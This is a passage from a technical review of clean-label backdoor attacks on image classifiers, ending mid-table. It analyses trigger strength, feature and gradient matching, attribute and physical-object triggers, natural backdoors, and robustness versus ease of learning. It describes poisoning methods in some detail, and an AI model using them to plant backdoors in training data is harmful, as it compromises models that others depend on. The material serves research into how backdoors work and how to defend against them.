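A simpler version of this third view would be that a trigger only has to be strong enough. The tests by Zhu and colleagues count against that: stronger warping took WaNet from 1% to 60%, but ISSBA stayed below 2% even at eight times its usual strength. (Their tables list the starting point of both series as 0, but its results are identical to those of the standard attacks, so it probably means the default strength.)

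Even in the WaNet series, some of the rise to 60% could come from damage to the image content rather than from a stronger trigger, because warping moves the photograph's own pixels.

The ISSBA result makes sense in terms of the Fisher ratio. For a fixed pattern, eight times the amplitude means 64 times the ratio. A pattern that differs between images behaves otherwise, because only the part common to all of them shifts the average, while the rest adds to the variance. Let $m$ be the common shift along the detector's direction, $v$ the natural variance, and $s^2$ the variance that the changing patterns add at strength 1. If the patterns are unrelated to the images, the ratio becomes

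$$\frac{\alpha^2 m^2}{2v + \alpha^2 s^2}$$

As $\alpha$ grows, this approaches a ceiling of $m^2/s^2$, because amplification strengthens the signal and its own noise together. A deep network isn't limited to such simple detectors, but the ceiling suggests why amplifying a per-image trigger may achieve so little.

The checkerboard provides a different kind of evidence against amplitude. With 20 poisoned images and changes of at most 4 in training, the success rate was 37% when the test trigger was equally faint. When Yang and colleagues tested the same model with the trigger at 10, the rate was 96%, the same as for a model trained at 10. The network had learned the pattern just as well from the faint version, but a faint trigger at test time could not outweigh the content of the images.

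Zhu and colleagues also found that fixed versions of both triggers did better than the per-image ones at every poisoning rate. One class makes up 1% of their dataset and they describe 1% as a low rate, so the higher rates must have included images from other classes with false labels. Most of this advantage therefore appeared where the image content did not support the label.

They support the experiment with a theorem. It treats the network as a kernel regression, a method that classifies an image by its similarity to each training image. The similarity of images $a$ and $b$ is

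$$K(a,b) = e^{-\gamma \lVert a-b\rVert^2}$$

where $\gamma > 0$ sets how quickly it falls with distance. The confidence in the target class is the total similarity to all images with that label, poisoned ones included, divided by the total similarity to the whole training set. Anything that brings a test image closer to the poisoned images therefore raises the confidence.

Suppose the test image is $x + t$, where $t$ is the trigger. If a poisoned training image $x_j + t$ carries the same trigger, the triggers cancel and the squared distance is just $\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2$. If it carries its own trigger $t_j$, the squared distance is

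$$\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2 + \lVert t - t_j\rVert^2 + 2\,(t-t_j)^\top (x-x_j)$$

If $\gamma = 1$ and the first, second and third terms are 1, 0.5 and 0, the similarity drops from 0.37 for the fixed trigger to 0.22 for the varying one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model is at least as confident about a fixed trigger as about a varying one.

The theorem assumes that the images come from a uniform distribution, that the classes are the same size, and that both attacks poison the same images by adding a pattern to the pixels. The last condition excludes WaNet, which warps images instead of adding a fixed pattern. A kernel regression also uses a fixed measure of similarity, whereas a deep network learns which features to compare.

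The proof also has a gap. It discards the second term of the distance and then requires the third to be non-negative, which Zhu and colleagues do not show. In the example above, a third term of −0.7 would raise the similarity to 0.45, higher than with the fixed trigger. If the third term is positive and negative equally often, independently of the images' similarity, the remaining bound averages zero or less and does not prove the conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because the discarded term always lowers the similarity when triggers vary.

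Yu and colleagues' theorem also suggests that varying the trigger between images can weaken the attack. Its bound on the attack's failures is proportional to a factor $\lambda$, which compares the triggers on other classes with those on the target class and equals 1 when the trigger is fixed. But varying triggers can still work in practice. The triggers in *COMBAT* depend on the image and still succeeded 98% of the time, presumably because a generator trained for attack success produces patterns with enough in common. Zhu and colleagues themselves kept per-image triggers and switched to meaningful attributes such as a hairstyle.

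### Whether the content has to be weakened

A backdoor attack can succeed even when the poisoned images are not hard to classify without the trigger, contrary to what Turner and colleagues had argued. Yang and colleagues' main experiment used 20 randomly chosen aeroplane images with their content intact. A few of these may have been hard to classify, and those few could account for most of the attack's success. But hard samples are a poor explanation for the 74% from a single random image, which in most runs would have been fairly typical of its class.

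The weaker claim still holds: image content hinders the learning of a trigger. The toy classifier learns a more distinctive trigger faster on every image, but it still takes longer on easy images than on hard ones. In *Wicked Oddities*, the *Narcissus* trigger also worked far better on hard images than on easy ones. The checkerboard trigger required poisoning a much larger share of the target class when the photographs were larger. Image content seems to determine how distinctive a trigger must be to work with a given number of poisoned images.

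It is harder to tell how much image content still hinders a trigger as distinctive as the checkerboard. Yang and colleagues did not try it with false labels or compare easy with hard images. With 20 poisoned images it already succeeds 96% of the time, so false labels or harder images could raise that rate only slightly. A single poisoned image would be a better test, because its success rate with a correct label is 74%. If a single mislabelled image did no better, image content would hardly hinder this trigger.

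## Fourth response: use meaningful features as triggers, or keep the trigger out of the training images

In the attacks described so far, the trigger is a pattern unrelated to the subject of the photograph, and during training it appears alongside content that already supports the label. An attacker can instead choose a trigger that belongs in the picture, such as a hairstyle, or leave the visible trigger out of the training images.

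### A hairstyle or a painting style as the trigger

When Zhu and colleagues strengthened faint triggers, the pictures soon looked damaged. They argue that this happens because such patterns are unrelated to the content of the image, so they act as noise to both people and networks. An attribute such as a hairstyle does not have this limit. Purple hair greatly changes a large part of a photograph, but the result still looks like someone with purple hair. The trigger can therefore be strong enough to dominate the features of the class without looking suspicious.

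For faces, the trigger was a tall purple hairstyle, added with a pretrained image editor. Ordinary photographs have no obvious equivalent, so their trigger was the style of an oil painting. With 80% of the target class poisoned in a dataset of 20 people, the hairstyle succeeded on 78% of test images on VGG-16 and 81% on ResNet-18. In a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the painting style succeeded on 66% on VGG-16 and 59% on ResNet-18. No other clean-label attack in the comparison exceeded 56% on faces or 19% on ImageNet. Other hairstyles succeeded on 74% to 87% of test images, and other painting styles on 56% to 64%.

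The comparison favours attributes, because the strongest rival could change each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255, while the attributes had no limit. It shows that a large change works, but not that its meaning helps the network. Networks learn the meaningless checkerboard from 20 images, so meaning probably matters mainly to people inspecting the data. A fairer test would compare the attribute with an equally large but meaningless change.

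An attribute also replaces some of the image content. Purple hair covers a person's own hair, and a painting style alters textures across the whole picture. In test images, this weakens the evidence for the true class, which the trigger has to outweigh. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often a model without a backdoor assigns edited images to the target class. Confusion alone can't explain the result on faces, though. If the hairstyle made every face unrecognisable and the errors spread evenly, only about 5% of the images would be assigned to the target person.

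Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was also higher with the attack than without it, by 2.6 percentage points on ResNet-18. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the repainted images acted as data augmentation. But those images all came from one class, which makes up only 1% of the test images. Recognizing that class perfectly could directly add at most one point, so some other difference between the training runs may have contributed.

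### What an 80% poisoning rate implies

With 80% of the target class poisoned, only 80 clean photographs of the target person remain, or 100 clean images of the target ImageNet class. These are the only images in the class that the network can't fit by using the trigger. Even so, the attack failed on about a fifth of the faces and more than a third of the ImageNet photographs, which suggests a large obstacle to learning the trigger, at least for these networks. With 60% poisoned, the attack still succeeded more than half the time on both datasets.

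But an attribute trigger can work at rates below the 80% used in that experiment. Yang and colleagues later ran the same kind of attack on smaller shares of the target class. It succeeded 35% of the time with 20 CIFAR-10 images (0.4% of the class), 83% with a tenth of a CIFAR-100 class, and 93% with 40% of an ImageNet-100 class. In the last test, the checkerboard succeeded 84% of the time.

The trigger and the poisoning rate alone don't easily explain the difference between the two ImageNet results. On ResNet-18, Zhu and colleagues obtained 59% with twice the class poisoning rate and nearly as many poisoned images. Their network had already learned ImageNet, while the one in the later test started from scratch, and the competition account predicts a difference in this direction. Image sizes and training settings also differed, so pretraining may not fully explain the gap.

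### Why the attribute must be rare in other classes

Zhu and colleagues recommend an attribute value that is rare elsewhere in the dataset, because images that have the attribute but a different label weaken the attack. An artificial pattern avoids this problem almost automatically, but a natural feature may not.

In the toy classifier, a few such exceptions do a lot of damage. Suppose 400 correctly labelled poisoned images each score +4 from their content, and $n$ images from other classes, each scoring −4, also have the attribute. The poisoned images push the trigger weight $w$ up and the exceptions push it down. It stops growing when

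$$400\,\big(1-\sigma(4+w)\big) = n\,\sigma(-4+w)$$

With four exceptions, $w$ stops at about 2.4, which raises the target-class probability of a test image from another class to only 17%. Even one exception stops it at about 3.2, short of the 4 needed to change the classifier's prediction. If the 400 poisoned images had false labels and scored −4, four exceptions would not stop $w$ until about 8.6. Once the network can recognise correctly labelled images, they push $w$ up so weakly that a few contrary examples can balance hundreds of them.

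The same problem affects everyday objects. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large photograph collection, for objects that often appear beside many others, such as jeans, which appear with guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. A model trained without a backdoor classified 0% of images containing the trigger object as the target class. The rate rose to 68% when the researchers relabelled such images as the target class and made them 20% of the training data.

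An object that appears with many classes is convenient for a dirty-label attack, because the attacker can relabel existing images that contain it. It is a poor clean-label trigger, though, because its presence does little to predict any one class. However, Wenger and colleagues did not try to associate the object with the target class using correct labels, so the 0% does not measure how much image content hinders a trigger.

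### Matching features

The other way to change the competition between the trigger and robust image features is to show the trigger only at test time. The poisoned training images instead carry faint perturbations that make the network respond as if it had seen the trigger. In these attacks, the attacker usually wants the model to misclassify images from one class, called the source class.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, did this by matching features. Let $t$ be an image of the target class, $\tilde{s}$ a source-class image with the trigger, and $f$ the list of features that a pretrained network computes from an image. The method looks for an image $z$ that solves

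$$\min_z \lVert f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z-t\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

The image $z$ looks like $t$ to a person and is correctly labelled, but its features in the network's later layers resemble those of $\tilde{s}$. If the victim keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only the last layer, that layer receives features close to those of a mislabelled image with a trigger.

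In this setting, the attack works almost as well with correct labels as with false ones. Saha and colleagues trained the last layer of AlexNet, an early image network, to distinguish pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones of the target class. Accuracy on source images with the trigger fell from 99% to 44%. A BadNets attack, with a visible trigger and false labels, lowered it to 42%. With 400 poisoned images, the two attacks lowered accuracy to 21% and 22%, respectively.

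This parity makes sense if the competition depends on the features available to the part of the network still being trained. A poisoned photograph may still show a dog, but the fixed layers output features closer to those of another object with a patch on it. The last layer can't use the dog to fit the label, so it has to use those features instead.

The advantage shrinks when the victim trains more of the network. In another test, Saha and colleagues matched features at an earlier layer, and accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 50% when the victim trained only the last layer to 65% when it trained the last three, so the attack became weaker. In *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), feature matching succeeded only 4% of the time on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. A network that learns its own features can use the natural content again. It may also compute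 features so different from the attacker's that they no longer match, and these experiments don't separate the two causes.

### Matching gradients

Souri and colleagues match the effect of training instead of the features of a particular network. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient that a surrogate model would receive from source-class images with the trigger and the target label. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ be the gradient from the perturbed, correctly labelled images. The method chooses the perturbations to minimise

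$$1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

This is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on the correctly labelled images then moves the weights in the same direction as training on falsely labelled ones would. Lederer and colleagues adopted this principle in *Silent Killer*, but combined it with an optimised trigger.

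With pixel values changed by at most 16, the attack success rate on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch was 85% with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, 50% with 100, and 25% with 50. Across three architectures, gradient matching averaged 80%. Feature matching averaged 4%, as did Turner and colleagues' method under the same limit on pixel changes.

The usual competition argument doesn't carry over directly, because the training images contain no visible trigger for the network to ignore, but the arithmetic behind it still applies. The formula compares the directions of the gradients but ignores their lengths, so an image can match perfectly and still move the weights very little if the network already classifies it confidently.

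When Souri and colleagues perturbed the target-class images with the largest gradients instead of random ones, the success rate rose from 34% to 63%, which fits this reasoning. Hard samples therefore help even when the poisoned images do not contain the trigger. The gain might also occur because the selected images are easier to align with the desired direction.

Another experiment departs further from the competition account. Souri and colleagues drew the poisoned images from all ten classes and kept every label, which goes beyond the usual definition of a clean-label attack. The success rate was 42% with 500 poisoned images and 67% with 1,500. An image of a ship labelled "ship" can apparently help train a network to output "bird" when a trigger is present. That image contains neither the trigger nor the target label, so its features can't compete with the trigger to explain the label.

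Gradient matching is also fragile. When the perturbations were computed on a ResNet-18, its success rate fell to about 30% on two other architectures. Yang and colleagues retested the attack on four datasets, and it succeeded 1% of the time or less on three of them. On CIFAR-10 they poisoned only 20 images and made smaller changes, so the low rate is unsurprising. Their 0% on ImageNet-100 is more puzzling. They poisoned 520 images with the same limit of 16, and Souri and colleagues had reached 44% on the full ImageNet with about 640. However, the retest used a single pair of classes, and results vary greatly from pair to pair.

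### Real objects as triggers

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) combines a meaningful trigger with training images that don't show it. The trigger is a real object in front of the camera. The attack poisons 26 to 30 photographs, about 10% of the target class, and its only change to them is a perturbation of at most 16 per pixel value.

One experiment used photographs of 100 people, and another used photographs of 46 animal species. All the networks were pretrained, and the table gives the results when the victim then trained every layer. The first attack shows the object in correctly labelled images of the target class. For the animals, the researchers pasted the object in digitally. The second attack uses real photographs of the source class that contain the object and have a false label.

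| Trigger object | Object visible, correct labels | Object visible, false labels | Feature matching | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0% | 99.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Fake beard | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 0.1% | 73% | 59% | 75% |
| Phone | 0% | 56% | 32% | 62% |

The first two columns again compare correct and false labels, here with real objects, and the gap is almost as wide as it can be. In the last two columns, the gap narrows or disappears when the perturbations imitate the source class with the object, even though every label remains correct. Feature matching, in a version that matches the average features of a whole set of images, again did better when the victim trained only the last layer, reaching 94% for the tennis ball and 88% for the phone. The original method of Saha and colleagues achieved about 1% or less on the two animal triggers when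 the victim trained every layer.

Dao and colleagues attribute gradient matching's narrow lead over false labels to generalisation. A tennis ball looks different in every photograph, and 27 mislabelled pictures capture few of those differences, whereas the perturbations can draw on many more. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because they computed the perturbations from half of the available trigger photographs and then measured success on all of them, including that half. Each figure also averages only three runs. The two-point lead for the tennis ball is within the variation between runs, and the five-point lead for the phone only slightly exceeds it.

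Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) examined what the perturbations contain in an earlier version of the work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. They removed every photograph of the source person from the training set and relabelled the perturbed photographs of the target person as the source person. A network trained on this set recognised 75% of real photographs of the source person. The perturbations evidently carried features of the source person's face, although they were twice as strong as usual in this test. This resembles the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues taught a network real classes from invisible patterns. The perturbations also showed the outline of the trigger object when enlarged.

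To the network, a poisoned photograph contains traces of another person wearing sunglasses, together with the target person's label, so it trains the network to let the trigger override the source person's face. The trigger's effect was also largely specific to that person. In one test of the 2024 version, the sunglasses worked for the source person in 97.5% of cases, but the network classified other people wearing them as the target in only 14%. If it had simply learned a strong link between sunglasses and the target class, the second figure should have been much higher. This is some of the better evidence that the lack of such training matters in other clean-label attacks, although the sunglasses may also have hidden more of the source person's distinctive features.

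### Sunglasses that worked without any poisoning

The zero success rates for visible objects with correct labels come from one pair of classes per trigger, and the result can depend heavily on the pair. In the 2024 version, Dao and colleagues added real, correctly labeled photographs of the target person in sunglasses to the training set, at 10% of the class. The attack never succeeded for four pairs of people, but it succeeded 81.5% of the time for the fifth.

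They suspected that the target person's ordinary photographs were responsible, since most showed black eyeglasses. In a closer test of such a pair, a ResNet-50 trained without poisoned images identified the source person in sunglasses as the target person in 26% of cases, and a VGG-16 did so in 16%. The sunglasses also hide part of the source person's face, but that alone would not explain these rates. Even if the model had misidentified every image, errors spread evenly over the other nine people would have labeled only 11% as the target.

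Adding 12 correctly labelled photographs of the target person in sunglasses, 5% of the class, raised the rate on ResNet-50 to 75%. Dao and colleagues then took a set with 23 such photographs and removed the 34 target-class images whose features were closest to those of the source person in sunglasses. The rate fell from 62% to 6%. Removing 34 random images instead gave a rate of 70%. Because the set had only 23 sunglasses photographs, at least 11 of the 34 closest images must have been ordinary ones. The final rate was also well below the original 26%, so ordinary pictures of eyeglasses probably contributed to the effect.

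In this case the trigger hardly competes with the image content, because it resembles something the network already uses to recognise the target person. Learning the content therefore helps the network learn the trigger. *Narcissus* may exploit a similar overlap with an artificial pattern, but here the overlap was in the dataset by accident.

Such accidents may be common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, which an attacker could exploit like planted ones. Most of the 20 kinds of planted backdoor they considered had a natural counterpart. A meaningful trigger's success rate therefore needs to be compared with its success rate on the same model trained on clean data. By that comparison, about 49 of the 75 percentage points for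 the sunglasses are due to the 12 added photographs, and the other 26 to photographs already in the dataset.

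## Does image content win because it is robust or because it is easy to learn?

Gao, Li and colleagues, who coined the phrase "antagonistic effects", say that the target class's robust features undermine the trigger, while Lederer and colleagues blame features that are easy to learn. Robustness and ease of learning are different properties. A robust feature still predicts the class after a small worst-case change to the image. An easy feature is one that a network starts to use after few examples or updates.

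A feature can be robust without being easy to learn, or the reverse. Suppose an image's class depends on whether two large squares have the same colour. This feature is robust because no faint change can hide the squares, but it is not easy to learn because the network has to compare them. The checkerboard trigger is easy to learn but not robust. Networks learn it from 20 images, but it changes each pixel value by at most 10, so an adversary with the same limit could subtract it completely.

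In natural images, robust features are often also easy to learn. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes robust features as strong signals and non-robust ones as faint and more numerous. A strong signal is harder for an adversary to erase, and gradient descent usually learns it faster.

A general reason to favour ease of learning is that ordinary training never includes worst-case perturbations. If two features take the same values on the training images, they reduce the loss equally well, even if an adversary could erase only one of them. Robustness can therefore hinder the learning of a trigger only through a property that accompanies robustness, such as a strong signal.

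### What survives when every image is perturbed

In the main experiment supporting the robustness explanation, Zhu and colleagues perturbed every training image, using a network trained to resist such changes. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Largest change per pixel value (out of 255) | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 84.7% | 78.1% |
| 8 | 83.9% | 75.7% |
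| 12 | 80.8% | 70.4% |
| 16 | 76.7% | 64.8% |

Changes of up to 4 lower accuracy by less than two percentage points, so faint perturbations clearly leave most of the useful content in place. It is less clear that the surviving content is robust. The perturbations target robust features and may spare many non-robust ones, and Ilyas and colleagues found that non-robust features can be enough to classify normal images.

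*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) uses "robustified" test images, which are built so that only the features a robust network uses help classify them. If Zhu and colleagues' networks had done well on such images, their accuracy would have come from robust features. The paper also argues that non-robust features respond to patterns entangled with those that robust features respond to, so it may be impossible to separate the two kinds of feature completely in an ordinary network.

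The experiment also provides little evidence about ease of learning, because Zhu and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training, and a network could reach 77% quickly or slowly.

### A little noise and two difficult digit pairs

Turner and colleagues added random noise to poisoned images of dogs before adding the trigger. A small amount of noise typically strengthened the attack, but a large amount made it fail.

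Robustness does not easily explain why a little noise helps. A feature that survives the worst small change should also survive a small random one, so the dog's robust features should have kept hindering the trigger. Ease of learning explains the benefit better, because noise can slow the learning of features that are still present. Turner and colleagues likewise argue that mild noise makes the images harder to classify while preserving their features to some extent. But their "small" noise may have exceeded the changes that a typical definition of robustness allows, so this evidence is only suggestive. Neither explanation predicts the failure under heavy noise, which Turner and colleagues attribute to a weak association with the trigger.

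Lederer and colleagues proposed the ease hypothesis to explain why their optimised trigger succeeded only about a quarter of the time for two pairs of digits. However, they computed a separate trigger for each pair, so these two triggers may have been poor. They did find that their method of computing triggers worked badly for MobileNetV2, a small network on which their full attack with an optimised patch succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 96% on ResNet-18.

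The 90 digit pairs would allow a proper test. One could measure how quickly a clean network learns each target digit and how well each trigger fools a clean network, then check which better predicts the attack's success. Lederer and colleagues report neither measurement for the individual pairs.

### Pushing a network towards robust features

Adversarial training changes which features are worth learning. For every training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, it searches for the small perturbation that most increases the loss, and then trains the network $f_\theta$ on the perturbed version:

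$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training makes non-robust features unreliable, so the network has to depend on robust ones. If robust image content hinders the learning of a trigger, adversarial training should make backdoors weaker.

Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (NeurIPS 2020), found the reverse. They put a small sticker in the corner of correctly labelled target-class images and compared ordinary with adversarial training. They give the poisoning rate as 5% of training examples, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, that can only mean 5% of the target class.

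| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on adversarial images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17% |
| | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64% |
| | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 4% |
| | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65% |

Weng and colleagues argue that the trigger is itself a robust feature. The sticker has high contrast, so an adversary who may change each pixel value by up to 8 can hardly alter it, and it always appears with the target label. Adversarial training removes many of the natural features that compete with the trigger but leaves the trigger intact. They support this with maps of how strongly each pixel affects the prediction. In the adversarially trained network, the influential pixels more closely matched what a person would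 look at.

The ease explanation also predicts this rise. Suppose the adversary lowers the content score of a typical poisoned image in the toy classifier from +4 to +1 but cannot affect the trigger. The trigger weight then reaches 4 in about 150 units of time instead of about 2,930, because the content fits the label less well. Accuracy on normal images dropped by 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on ImageNet, so classification had become much harder. On MNIST it hardly changed, but the network was training on adversarial images, and it misclassified 6.6% of adversarial images at test time. The results do count against the simplest robustness claim, that a network relying more on robust content learns triggers less well.

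A trigger that erased the blue channel in a small region also became more effective with adversarial training. Its success rate rose from 34% to 72% on CIFAR-10 and from 1% to 16% on ImageNet. This trigger is mostly robust by the formal definition, because erasing a colour channel can change a pixel value by 100 or more, far beyond the adversary's limit of 8. Weng and colleagues call it non-robust from a human perspective, and it is hard for people to see, but its higher success rate doesn't show that a trigger's robustness is irrelevant.

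In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a range of limits. They poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-10 with a patch, again keeping the labels correct. The success rate rose with the adversary's limit, reaching 100% at 12, but was close to zero at 16. Neither explanation predicts that collapse. A high-contrast patch still survives changes of 16, and the image content had become harder to fit, with accuracy on normal images down to about 70%.

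They also tried an adversary that moves pixels instead of changing their values. This reduced the patch's success rate to 3%, with 84% accuracy on normal images. Random distortions that lowered accuracy just as much left the success rate at 45%. Harder classification can't explain this difference, because accuracy was the same. Gao, Wu and colleagues conjecture that moving the pixels distorts the trigger itself. (They list a 100% success rate without any distortion, which would leave no room for the rise they describe at small limits, so the two tests may have used different poisoning settings.)

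Another of their triggers, a faint picture blended into the whole image, had its success rate fall from 98% to 5% when the adversary could change pixel values by 4. That attack used false labels, but it fits the same pattern, in which a trigger's success when training includes an adversary depends heavily on whether the trigger can survive the adversary's changes.

### Frequency, strength and ease

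Research on "simplicity bias" and "shortcut learning" covers the more general question of which of several predictive features a network will use. One proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, in which a network fits its training examples with one feature, and its updates then become too small for it to learn other useful features. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this effect that closely resembles a clean-label attack, although they do not mention backdoors.

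In their model, every example of a class contains a feature $x_1$, a fraction $\lambda$ also contains $x_2$, and neither feature occurs in the other class. For a clean-label attack, $x_1$ is the image content, $x_2$ is the trigger and $\lambda$ is the class poisoning rate. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. An input containing only $x_2$ then gets a probability of at most

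$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

The logarithm is the network's score for $x_1$ alone, so the trigger's score can be at most $\lambda$ times the content's score. At 99% confidence, a trigger on a tenth of the class's images can by itself give that class a probability of at most 61%, even though the trigger never appears in the other class. To overcome a truck's content score of −4, the trigger would need to be on at least 87% of the class's images.

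In this model, the content wins because it appears more often than the trigger, a cause that arguments about robust features tend to leave out. The content is no more robust or complex than the trigger, and its signal is equally strong. The proof assumes a small network and a very simple dataset, and real triggers can exceed the bound if their signal is stronger. If the trigger is $k$ times as strong as the content, the same reasoning limits its score to $\lambda k^2$ times the content's. A checkerboard on 20 of 5,000 images would need to be about 15 times as strong as the content to overcome a score of −4.

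Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph in a dataset. The trained network classified test images altered in the same way perfectly, but got only 43% of unaltered ones right. They attribute this to the frequency of the brightness cue, but brightness is also much easier to detect than whiskers, so the experiment doesn't show whether frequency or ease of detection caused the result.

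*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the theory to features of different strengths. For a simplified network with two features that influence the same examples, it proves that strengthening the dominant feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The paper's example is more informative about robustness. In it, a network has to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. Shifting the groups slightly to open a narrow gap between them led the network to use only the horizontal coordinate. The resulting boundary was easy to learn but less safe than a curved one, because it ran so close to the points that small changes could push them across it.

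Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, object that "strength" in that theory combines predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, with availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In generated data where they could set the two separately, networks relied more on the more available of two equally predictive features. With a large enough advantage in availability, networks relied more on that feature even when it was less predictive. This bias was small in linear models and grew with a network's depth. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the class less reliably.

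A clean-label trigger is rare, so image content predicts the label far better across the whole dataset. The trigger's only possible advantage is availability, or how easy it is to learn, and the checkerboard seems highly available. However, Hermann and colleagues mostly raised availability by amplifying a feature, which also makes it more robust. They got a similar bias by passing the less favoured feature through extra nonlinear layers, which comes closer to changing availability alone.

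*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation to the true label. So even predictivity and availability are hard to separate in ordinary datasets.

### Whether learning order explains the difference

A feature could also dominate because the network learned it first. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) studied networks given an easy feature that predicted the label correctly 65% of the time and a harder one that did so 90% of the time. The networks learned the easy feature first and relied on it less as they learned the harder one. But even at the end of training, they used the harder feature less than 80% of the time.

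*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks on the hard feature before introducing the easy one. This narrowed the gap between the two, but the easy feature still dominated the networks' internal representations. So pretraining on ImageNet may not be the only reason WaNet's trigger failed in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

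Evidence conflicts on whether networks learn robust features first. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses a mathematical model in which an ordinarily trained network learns non-robust features while its response to robust ones is still close to zero. If the same holds for photographs, non-robust content is the first to lower the loss on poisoned images. But *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) found that a network's early layers responded most consistently to clean and perturbed images near the start of training. However, this measures the stability of whole layers, and a stable layer may contain features that do little to predict the class.

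### A theory of trigger learning from 2026

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how strong a trigger must be when few examples carry it. In their model, each of two classes is a cloud of points. The attacker adds the trigger to a fraction $\pi$ of one class, which shifts those points, and gives them the other class's label. For small $\pi$, the trigger's strength must be proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the model's features are fixed, but only to $\pi^{-1/4}$ if the model learns a feature suited to the trigger. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be 10 times as strong with fixed features and about 3.2 times as strong with learned ones. Networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also needed weaker triggers when they could learn features.

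Seddik and Seddik consider only false labels, but the linear version of their model also shows what correct labels change. Let $S$ be the distance from the centre of each class to the midpoint between them, in units of the spread within a class. A model trained on clean data with squared loss gives the centres outputs of $\pm S^2/(1+S^2)$, where the labels are $\pm1$. The remaining errors on poisoned examples are then

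$$\text{correct label: } \frac{1}{1+S^2} \qquad\qquad \text{false label: } \frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}$$

The initial push on the trigger's weight is proportional to this error, so correct labels weaken the push by a factor of $1+2S^2$. With $S=2$, which corresponds to 97.7% accuracy, this factor is nine.

Robustness does not affect this result. If the distance between the classes and the spread within them both shrink a hundredfold, $S$ stays the same, even though an adversary can erase the content with much smaller changes. How well the content separates the classes determines the size of the push. However, the calculation assumes that the model has finished learning the content, and a real network would take longer to learn such a faint signal.

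### Correctly labelled images with a cue in every class

Research on protecting data from unauthorised training comes closest to directly comparing robust content with an easy cue. "Unlearnable examples" are correctly labelled images with added cues, one kind for each class, that a network learns instead of the content. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, with the same position and colour throughout a class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified only 15.6% of normal test images correctly, compared with 94.0% after normal training.

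A network can evidently rely on an easier cue instead of robust content, even content it has already learned. The altered images kept their recognisable content, since a network trained on clean images recognised 99.5% of them. A network that had already learned CIFAR-10 also lost its ability to generalise when the researchers continued training it on the altered images. When they swapped the pixels between images, the predictions of a network trained on the altered set followed the pixel in 72% of cases.

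Faint noise designed to minimise the training loss had a similar effect, reducing accuracy to 19.6%. Under adversarial training, the network learned the image content despite this noise and reached 83.0% on normal images, but it reached only 10.6% when the training images carried both the noise and the altered pixel. A network can therefore learn a faint cue instead of robust content in ordinary training, yet learn the content under adversarial training. This is the best evidence that ease matters more than robustness when training doesn't require robustness. But every training image carried a cue, so the content was no more common than the cue, whereas in most clean-label attacks it is.

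Researchers have not yet settled what makes a cue easy to learn. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds its cues on the observation that simple linear models can recognise many effective perturbations, but *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) shows that perturbations can work without being linearly separable. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, although the definitions in use all include being easy to learn.

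### An experiment that would separate them

A decisive experiment would vary the robustness and the ease of the image content independently. The trigger, the number of poisoned images and the correct labels would stay the same. Artificial content makes this possible:

| Content that identifies the target class | Prediction if robustness hinders the trigger | Prediction if ease hinders the trigger |
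|---|---|---|
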